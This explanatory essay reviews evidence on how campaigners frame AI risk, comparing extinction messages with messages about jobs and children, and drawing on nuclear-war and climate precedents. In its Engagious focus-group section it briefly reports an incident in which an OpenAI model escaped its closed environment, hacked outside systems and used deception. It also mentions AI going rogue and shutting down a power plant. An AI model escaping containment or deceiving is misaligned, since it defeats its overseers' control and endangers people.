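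Surveying people immediately after an extinction message might underestimate its effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that people resist such messages because they avoid thinking about death. Among samples that answered the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. More than two weeks later, the figures were 0.35 and 0.46. People may push the thought of death away at first and take the message in later, but Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data did not support this idea. The later figure for messages that mentioned death also comes from only 14 samples.

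Fear appeals may change opinions more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

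## Tests of extinction messages against jobs, children and other harms

The experiments on fear and hope varied the tone of a warning about AI but not its subject, which campaigners also have to choose. Between October 2025 and August 2026, three groups tested messages about extinction or catastrophe alongside messages about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and danger to children. Two of the groups ranked the messages, and extinction came last in both rankings. The third group found a way to make catastrophe more believable.

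### Eighteen messages in competition

Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and reported the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

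The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

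In an invented example, 100 people see the same four messages. A message's score is the number of people who pick it as most compelling, minus the number who pick it as least compelling, divided by the number who saw it.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
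| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because nobody can call all of them "very compelling". But the scores in the table always add up to zero, because everyone picks one winner and one loser, so a score of −0.35 doesn't mean that the extinction message put anyone off. The table could look the same if the jobs message would persuade 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message would persuade 8, or if the jobs message would persuade nobody and the extinction message would drive away 4 people who would otherwise have signed.

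Only a survey experiment that counted signatures and included a control group that read no message could distinguish these cases. MaxDiff also relies on people's guesses about what would motivate them, and those guesses may be wrong.

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least across the three wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk messages had the lowest average, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

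Each theme was judged on only three wordings, which is a small sample. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better extinction message might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style. For jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than appeals to consensus.

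The ranking also doesn't reflect a weakness in the top theme, jobs. People in focus groups cared deeply about it but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

### A British trial of different harms

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a test that comes closer to measuring persuasion. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, described an experiment that would present separate groups with different AI harms. The researchers planned to measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

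In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a preregistered trial with 3,467 British participants, randomly assigning people to read about different harms from AI. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, describes the trial. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

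The essay doesn't explain how Social Change Lab scaled the index, so the gap between 100 and 14 is hard to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers gave the strongest harm that value and measured the others against it. If so, the index doesn't show how much readers' willingness to act changed. Suppose a score of 0 meant that 20% of readers were willing to act and 100 meant that 30% were. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean 21.4%. If 100 meant only 22%, a score of 14 would mean 20.3%, and the best and worst messages would be less than two percentage points apart.

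Signatures are better evidence than an index of willingness, but the essay gives only the total. A high total doesn't show that any of the texts worked, because many people might have signed without reading one. The useful comparison is between the groups. Social Change Lab had planned to have eight. If it kept to that number, each had about 430 people, and if 26% signed overall, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be

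1.96 × √(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 430) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 points.

A gap of three or four points between the environmental and extinction groups could therefore easily be due to chance, though a real gap of that size could matter to a campaign.

The essay lists three things that moved people from concern to action: anger, harm that is arriving now, and concern for others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits the low score for extinction, since it is hard to be angry about something that nobody has done yet. However, people who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier, and the same caveat applies to the feelings measured in the Oxford experiment.

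The news may also have affected the results. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week that a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, peaked. The harm that alarms people most may not be the one that gets them to act. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* cites research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

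The British and American tests gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in America and scored a middling 58 in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so it doesn't show whether data centres and water use would have scored higher than jobs there too.

### Where executives failed and an incident succeeded

In the summer of 2026, the American research firm Engagious looked for a script that would make people take catastrophic risk seriously. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

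The first script told listeners to worry about catastrophe because three AI executives, Musk, Altman and Amodei, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The 2023 extinction statement had relied partly on the same kind of authority.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked outside systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect", with the later groups thinking that catastrophe could happen rather than treating it as conjecture, as the first groups had.

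The result is promising, but the design is weak. Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants, and people in a focus group influence one another. The firm also dropped from the script the argument that AI makes people "dumber", which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The incident is a likely cause of the improvement, but comparing the two rounds can't isolate its effect.

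Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the incident, and then catastrophe, including AI that threatens humans on its own. The script ends with remedies, including government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for shutting AI down in a crisis. The firm had expected this order to work before it started, and didn't compare it with a script that opened with the incident or with extinction.

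Participants in the first round supported the remedies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore not need the extinction message to win support for government testing. They may still need it to make people care what the tests are for, because someone who supports testing out of worry about scams won't notice if the law leaves out loss of control.

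A larger survey also suggests that people take loss of control seriously when it is described concretely. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Among voters nationally, 70% supported penalties if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% did if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% wanted penalties for bad help with studying, so respondents weren't just agreeing to everything. But they didn't have to choose between the suicide and power plant scenarios, as they would have in a MaxDiff test.

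### Did concern about loss of control halve?

As further evidence against extinction messages, the essay on LessWrong reports that, according to the Seismic Foundation, public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction became more common. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Seismic's own staff co-wrote, describes this concern as steady at around 60%, citing a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's survey from 2025.

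Seismic carried out that survey in June 2025, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A fall over two years must therefore come from comparing it with an older poll, probably one that asked a different question. The 36% could also be the share who chose a stronger answer, such as "very concerned", while the 60% includes people with milder worries. The 2023 polls had already shown how much wording affects answers about AI.

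The paper is the more reliable source here. It was written by people who know the survey, and it argues that extinction messages had failed. A halving of concern would have been their best evidence, so they are very unlikely to have left it out. Campaigners should not rely on the claim that concern collapsed, though "steady" is also a rough description, because it too comes from comparing different surveys.

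In Seismic's survey, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. If about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about losing jobs to it, the number of people worried can't explain why messages about jobs did so much better in the tests.

A smaller American study also found a good deal of worry about advanced AI. In Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 403 people rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and jobs ranked fourth. Superintelligence ranked lower, but people were still at least "somewhat concerned" about it on average, as they were about everything except the possibility that AI itself might suffer. People who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the others (the average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48).

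### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail to move people. The first is that reminders of death make people defensive. According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from the thought of dying by avoiding it and by holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

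The authors acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Their own results cast doubt on the first reason. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten people with death, but messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The authors' best example of a story that did engage the public is the suicide of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. They show that Google searches for "AI suicide" far outnumbered searches for "AI extinction", which peaked at a low level when the extinction statement came out in May 2023. The theory could fit this example if another person's death is less threatening than one's own, but that wouldn't explain the result for weapons. The fearful article in the Oxford experiment also didn't drive many readers into denial.

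Extinction may seem remote because people underestimate exponential growth, and the British trial suggests that people act on harms they think are arriving now. However, none of the three tests measured how well people understood exponential growth. People may also think superintelligence is far away because the chatbots they use make silly mistakes, or because they have heard such predictions before. Researchers could test whether underestimating the pace of AI progress weakens the extinction message by explaining that pace to half of the participants before they read it. If it does, the message should be noticeably more effective for that half.

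The explanation that people lack a personal reference point has more support, though the reference point may not need to be personal. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most to messages about jobs and children, but many people that age no longer have a job to lose. People without children ranked messages about children second. In Travis M.'s study, 43% of participants worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves. The incident in the Engagious script hadn't happened to anyone in the room, and it may have worked because it was a real event.

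If so, extinction messages may have performed badly partly because people had to imagine something without precedent. Each real failure of control makes that easier. The American message test took place nine months before the dial tests, and the British trial at least four months before, so extinction messages might score better if either were repeated.

### Building pressure from nearer harms

Supporters of leading with nearer harms make a political argument. Respondents in Seismic's survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that lobbyists and officials tend to decide issues few voters care about, and that the AI industry can afford more lobbyists than its critics, but that votes count for more when an issue is prominent. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns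 on the power of technology companies, also wants people to see AI as part of their "material lives" rather than as an "abstract tech thing", according to the institute's *facing a changing industry ai activists rethink their strategy*.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots might produce laws that also help protect people from superintelligence. A legislature responding to teenage suicides could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. A regulator with those powers could then use them on models that might escape control. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy.

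Britain offers a partial precedent for concern about children leading to AI regulation. After a girl, Molly Russell, died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had been showing her. The case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which gives a regulator powers over online platforms. Ministers have since extended the act to AI chatbots, and Parliament rejected calls to repeal it. But extending it from social media to chatbots was a short step, because both can show harmful material to children, and the act doesn't stop a company from building an AI system that it cannot control.

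There is some evidence that politicians would gain votes by acting on nearer harms. In an experiment within their survey, Toscano and Stone described a candidate to each respondent, randomly choosing the candidate's party and position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support by promising to make AI companies liable for harms to children. No candidate promised to limit superintelligence, so the experiment can't show whether that would win more votes than the promise on liability.

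The best evidence beyond surveys is opposition to data centres. The LessWrong essay counts more than 800 local groups in 49 American states and describes a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. It compares this with the roughly 300 people at a London protest that PauseAI helped to organise. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition is easier than marching. The townspeople also had a realistic chance of winning because a planning decision could stop the project, while no local decision could stop superintelligence. The difference in participation may therefore depend on whether people have a workable remedy as much as on which harm they fear.

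Some organisers already lead with nearer harms. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, the call for a march through London on 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres, copyright and invasions of privacy, but does not mention extinction.

### Why some campaigners still lead with extinction

The main objection is that people who are angry about one harm will demand a law against only that harm. Residents who block a data centre because of its water use have little reason to object when the company builds it somewhere else. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, but a reporting law wouldn't affect how anyone trains a model. Even liability is a poor defence against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It could still make companies more careful about smaller accidents, including some losses of control.

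In the energy experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's electricity use slightly raised Americans' support for environmental rules and reduced their support for subsidies for adopting AI. Neither policy limits how powerful a system anyone may build. Leicht's worry about other causes taking over a broad movement applies here too, since public support for regulating AI doesn't come mainly from safety arguments.

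Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that campaigns could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, and that opponents could dismiss them as a moral panic. Social Change Lab had described a similar limitation before its trial, in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). It said existing protests against AI were scattered and local, and addressed "specific harms rather than the larger systemic risks".

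In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and a separate one that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This is some evidence that advocates don't need to campaign on nearer harms to get laws on catastrophic risk, although public anger about chatbots may have made legislators readier to regulate AI in general.

One PauseAI organiser tried recruiting people through concerns other than extinction, and changed his mind after about a year. He had expected these recruits to come to worry about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but as far as he could tell, nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. He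 now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does, and that momentum from other causes would have taken it in the wrong direction.

His experience shows that recruits from nearer causes don't join automatically, but he gives no comparable figure for extinction, so we can't conclude that it recruits better. Artists may have ignored PauseAI because its name and reputation already suggested a different cause. Copyright wasn't among the themes in the American test, so its failure is weak evidence about jobs or children.

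Soares's case for speaking without embarrassment suggests a different objection, that a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about water bills may lose people's trust when they find out. None of the three tests measured this loss of trust. It would probably happen months later, when a journalist or an opponent revealed what the campaign was really about.

The objection about trust applies much more strongly to leaving extinction out than to mentioning it second. The Engagious script begins with jobs and children, but it also includes the claim that AI could threaten humanity by itself. Someone who worries about both can use the whole script honestly. In the Zurich experiments, reading about extinction didn't make people care less about immediate harms, so including it probably wouldn't weaken the rest of the message. On the present evidence, the most sensible approach for a general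 audience is to start with something that has already happened, preferably a real failure of control, and then state the fear of extinction plainly, along with a measure that addresses it.

A randomised trial could test that advice. One group would read about jobs, another about extinction, and a third about a real incident followed by extinction, while a fourth would read nothing. Everyone could then sign two petitions, one for help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and one for a binding limit on superintelligence. The petition in the British trial asked for AI regulation in general, which people could sign for almost any reason. With two petitions, researchers could see whether anger about jobs produces any support for the limit, or only for help for workers.

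## What warnings about nuclear war and climate change did

People on both sides of the argument about AI appeal to older warnings. Some who want to warn the public cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as proof that a frightening story can change a president's mind. Others cite climate change, on which Americans divided by party while scientists came to agree. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay by someone who works on AGI safety, uses climate polls to argue that advocates must prevent the same split over AI.

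### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans told pollsters they supported a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its word. *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how groups campaigning for a freeze hoped the television film *The Day After* would bring them recruits. They held viewing parties and gave hundreds of interviews, while conservatives predicted public hysteria. About 100 million people watched the film on 20 November 1983, seeing missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors die of radiation sickness, but the telephone hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls.

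Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or nuclear weapons. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaign opposed.

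Immediately after the film, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, told ABC's audience that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had long rested on that belief. The film recommended no policy, so the government could present its own as the remedy, which may explain why frightened viewers rallied to Reagan. Support for a freeze was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

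Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. But they had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. They also thought survival of such a war was less likely, and fewer wanted to survive it.

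Many of these changes appeared among people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity around the film. Other news could have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Witte's model would predict that frightened people who feel less effective turn to avoidance, but these people became more willing to act. Perhaps few of them acted, which would explain why Crossen and colleagues found no surge of activity.

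### Whether fear of nuclear war changed Reagan's policy

A film that doesn't change voters' views of policy could still affect someone with power. Reagan watched *The Day After* before the public did. "It's very effective and left me greatly depressed," he wrote in a diary entry reproduced in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. But in the same entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent.

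Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) argues that the film of the same name and other events in autumn 1983 led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy. He privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and that autumn gave him several reasons for alarm. One was that Soviet forces had mistaken Able Archer, a NATO exercise, for possible preparations for an attack.

Overpeck found that the film had no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks. He also had officials speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield he had announced eight months before the film. Fear of nuclear weapons had led him to develop more technology, much as fear of AGI helped lead people to start OpenAI.

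In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles. It is hard to tell how much the film contributed to this. Reagan had proposed the core of the treaty in November 1981, before the film came out, and Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was much more willing to make concessions than his predecessors.

The freeze movement has a stronger claim to have changed what Reagan said. In April 1982, as the campaign was growing, he said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against it that he was with them. One of his defence officials had said that people could survive such a war by digging holes and covering them with doors and dirt. The movement made talk like that politically damaging. It also won a non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives in 1983, but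 Reagan never accepted a freeze. Historians would need records of Reagan or his advisers changing a negotiating position because of the protesters to credit them with the treaty. It is safer to conclude that the movement encouraged a president who already hated nuclear weapons to say so, and made arms talks more attractive to him.

### The objection from Hiroshima

Any comparison between nuclear war and AI has to account for the fact that people in 1983 already knew one bomb could destroy a city, because it had happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The film's writer could also use two American government publications on the effects of nuclear weapons. A screenwriter who wanted to show a superintelligence killing everyone would have to invent the method, and viewers who found it silly could dismiss the danger. This difference seems to matter, since the focus groups took catastrophe more seriously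 after hearing about a real AI incident.

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and others warned the public about a nuclear danger without precedent. They argued that smoke from even a small nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" and perhaps human extinction. They relied on models, much as people who warn about superintelligence rely on arguments, but nobody disputed the power of the weapons they were warning about.

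Hiroshima probably made nuclear war easier to believe in. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected one within a few years. But many people who shared that fear disagreed about whether a nuclear freeze or a larger arsenal would protect them better. A catastrophe caused by AI could similarly divide the public between those who want to stop development and those who want to get ahead of China.

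### How Americans split over climate change

In 1990, Republicans and Democrats worried about global warming almost equally. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. She combined people's worry about six environmental problems into a score from 0 to 18, and estimated the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The gap grew from 1.0 point in 1990 to 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

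Democrats and Republicans also came to disagree more about the facts. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought global warming had already begun rose from 46% to 76%, while among Republicans it fell from 47% to 41%. The evidence became stronger during that decade, and in 2007 the United Nations' climate panel called warming "unequivocal".

Ignorance doesn't explain the split well. In 1992, 22% of Americans said they did not understand global warming at all, compared with 3% in 2010. Democrats who said they understood it well worried more than other Democrats, but Republicans who said the same worried less than other Republicans. This gives campaigners reason to doubt that people only need to hear about the risk from AI.

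Guber's explanation is elite cues, signals from trusted politicians or public figures about what to think. Most voters can't check a climate model, so they rely on people they trust. Learning more about an issue doesn't divide the public while party leaders agree, but once they disagree, the people who follow the issue most closely also learn which side their party is on. Guber's evidence is only a correlation, and people may claim to understand an issue because they already have a strong opinion about it. A study of the 1997 debate over the Kyoto climate treaty found the opposite pattern, in which party cues had the most effect on people who knew little.

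Close elections provide better evidence. Meyer (2018) compared states where a Republican narrowly won the governorship with states where one narrowly lost. These states should be otherwise similar, so any later difference in opinion probably comes from the election result. A Republican victory made Republican residents 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats.

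*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more had greater doubts about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Political argument therefore seems to have created doubts about climate change that a general distrust of science would not have produced.

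### Whether alarm or organised opposition caused the split

Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. Concern about global warming rose at first, and by 2008 it was at its highest level since the late 1990s, according to *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.* But by 2010, 28% of Americans worried about it "a great deal", down 13 percentage points from 2007.

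Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democrats' prominence in climate coverage pushed Republicans towards climate scepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked messages from Democratic politicians. In their experiment on 3,000 Americans, which they describe in the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it. In 2007 more than half of Fox News stories about climate change featured Al Gore, while organised deniers of climate science appeared in at most a quarter of news articles between 1984 and 2014.

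The rival explanation is that companies deliberately created the doubt. According to *Foundations of climate change denial*, fossil fuel firms and others that depended on them started a campaign against climate science more than three decades ago, and the conservative movement soon joined it. An analysis cited in *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* found that 130 of 141 books sceptical of environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, had links to conservative think tanks.

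*Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* traces the countermovement to the environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, decades before Gore's film, which makes it hard to blame the film for the opposition. After the Reagan administration attacked environmental rules directly and met a backlash, opponents learned to attack the science instead. They organised because regulation threatened their interests, and it would have threatened them however calmly scientists had spoken.

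But the denial campaign doesn't fully explain the split between the parties either. Merkley and Stecula date the campaign's peak in the media to the late 1990s, when Republicans and Democrats were still equally likely to think that warming had begun. It may have worked slowly, by giving Republican politicians arguments that they later passed on to voters. Meyer's finding shows how much such politicians could matter. Democrats' prominence then helped Republican voters to see climate change as a Democratic issue. Guber also found that the parties had moved apart on air pollution, soil contamination and tropical rainforests, so some of the split came from American politics polarising more widely.

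None of these studies separates the effect of alarm from the effect of who spoke about climate change, and a reassuring film by Gore might have annoyed Republicans just as much. The climate evidence is therefore a better argument against letting AI risk become associated with one party than against mentioning extinction.

### Whether frightening climate messages paralyse people

The meta-analysis of fear appeals included few messages about the environment, but a recent field experiment tested whether alarming climate advertisements get people to act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that researchers working with the protest group Extinction Rebellion showed more than 350,000 people in three British cities different Facebook advertisements for local talks. Urgent instructions drew more engagement than polite invitations, and pictures of damage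 such as flooding drew more than pictures of protests or of diverse groups of people. Advertisements that combined an urgent instruction with a picture of damage drew the most engagement.

Clicking on an advertisement is a small act, and the researchers did not measure whether people's opinions changed. The advertisements also paired the threat with something easy to do, as Witte's model recommends. The results are therefore weak evidence about warnings that offer no remedy, like *The Day After*, which left people feeling less able to make a difference.

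The result is also a reason to be careful with rankings of AI messages. In earlier focus groups, people had said they preferred the polite requests. The American test in which extinction messages came last relied on similar judgements about which messages were compelling.

### What disruptive protest does

Some activists block roads or damage property. This could hurt the rest of their movement by association, or help it by making other groups look reasonable, a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate.

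Participants first read about an activist group whose demands and tactics were each randomly assigned to be moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

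Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 after people had read about radical tactics and 69.3 after they had read about peaceful ones, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was about the same size in the animal rights experiment. Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment. Although radical tactics increased support for the moderate climate group, they did not change support for climate policies.

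Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have favoured this result, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. Outside an experiment, opponents can try to persuade the public that moderates and radicals are the same people, which is Leicht's worry about AI safety. Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres was a radical demand made by ordinary means, in a magazine article, and the experiments give little support to the hope that such a demand makes a modest law look more reasonable.

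Protest can also damage its own cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement behind them. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial of real news coverage. Her team randomly chose 100 articles about disruptive environmental protests, favouring widely read ones, and compared 2,573 people who had each just read one article with 649 who had read none.

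| Outcome | Share among people who read no article | Reported change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem facing the UK | 13% | +13% |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5% |

Vandeweerdt doesn't specify whether these changes are relative or in percentage points, which matters a great deal for salience. A relative rise of 13% would take the share from 13% to 14.7%, while a rise of 13 points would double it to 26%. She reports that all three changes lie outside the margin of error. For a relative rise in salience, the simplest estimate of that margin is

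1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 649 + 0.147 × 0.853 / 2,573) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

A rise of 1.7 points would be well within the margin of error, so the changes are almost certainly in percentage points. Even then, the gain in policy support is the least certain result. It was 3 points, and the same calculation gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the researchers must have used a more precise method, perhaps one that adjusts for differences between participants.

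Readers' concern about climate change and their intentions to act did not measurably change. Vandeweerdt leans towards thinking the protests did more good than harm, because policy support probably matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. The study compared reading about the protests with reading nothing, so an environmental article that didn't mention protests might have raised salience as much.

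In two earlier experiments, people who read about disruptive protests also became more likely to name climate change as an important issue, but less supportive of the protesters' demands. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) found that Danes who read about activists blocking a road to stop new motorways became more favourable to the motorways. Support for the policies in the British trial may have risen because they were not what the protesters in each article were demanding.

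Research on a whole campaign found smaller shifts in public opinion in either direction. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* used surveys and news coverage to study a British group known for blocking roads. The group made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to discuss them, without turning the public against cutting emissions. If AI protests work similarly, disruption would be most useful for drawing attention to a measure that people support once they hear of it.

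### How AI resembles and differs from each precedent

AI regulation, like the nuclear freeze, had majority support before most of the public warnings, and in both cases there were doubts that a rival country would keep to an agreement. Some of the people in charge of AI also fear it, as Reagan feared nuclear war. But governments owned the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev scrapped, and no company lost customers as a result. Private companies build AI, and millions of people find it useful. Inspectors could also count missiles, whereas an AI treaty would have to limit computing power and software that can be copied.

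AI is economically more like climate change than nuclear war. A rich industry stands to lose from regulation, the benefits of the technology arrive before the worst of the predicted harm, and many conservatives dislike the obvious remedy. The history of climate denial suggests that such an industry will organise against a binding rule when one looks likely, whether or not campaigners have used the word "extinction".

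AI experts disagree about extinction far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so opponents of AI rules don't need to manufacture doubt. On the other hand, the best-known people to warn about AI include scientists with no party role and Elon Musk, who backed Donald Trump in 2024. No single politician is as closely identified with the danger as Gore was with climate change. When the 2023 warnings appeared, American party differences over AI were still small and unsettled, as they were over global warming in 1990. The climate split took about two decades to develop. If AGI arrives sooner than that, a split that develops as slowly may be less of a concern for campaigners, but they will have less time to recover if one develops quickly.

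## California's SB 1047 and the industry's counter-campaign

"Doomer" became a political label in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. But two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much AI safety research, and many commentators concluded that people who feared AI had tried to stop the company from the inside. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned to the job within five days.

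With little evidence, journalists described a war between "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, likewise blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and lawyers whom OpenAI hired to investigate agreed the following March. Still, opponents of AI regulation could now present its supporters as a faction that had nearly wrecked the best-known AI company in the world.

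### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used over 10²⁶ calculations. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying.

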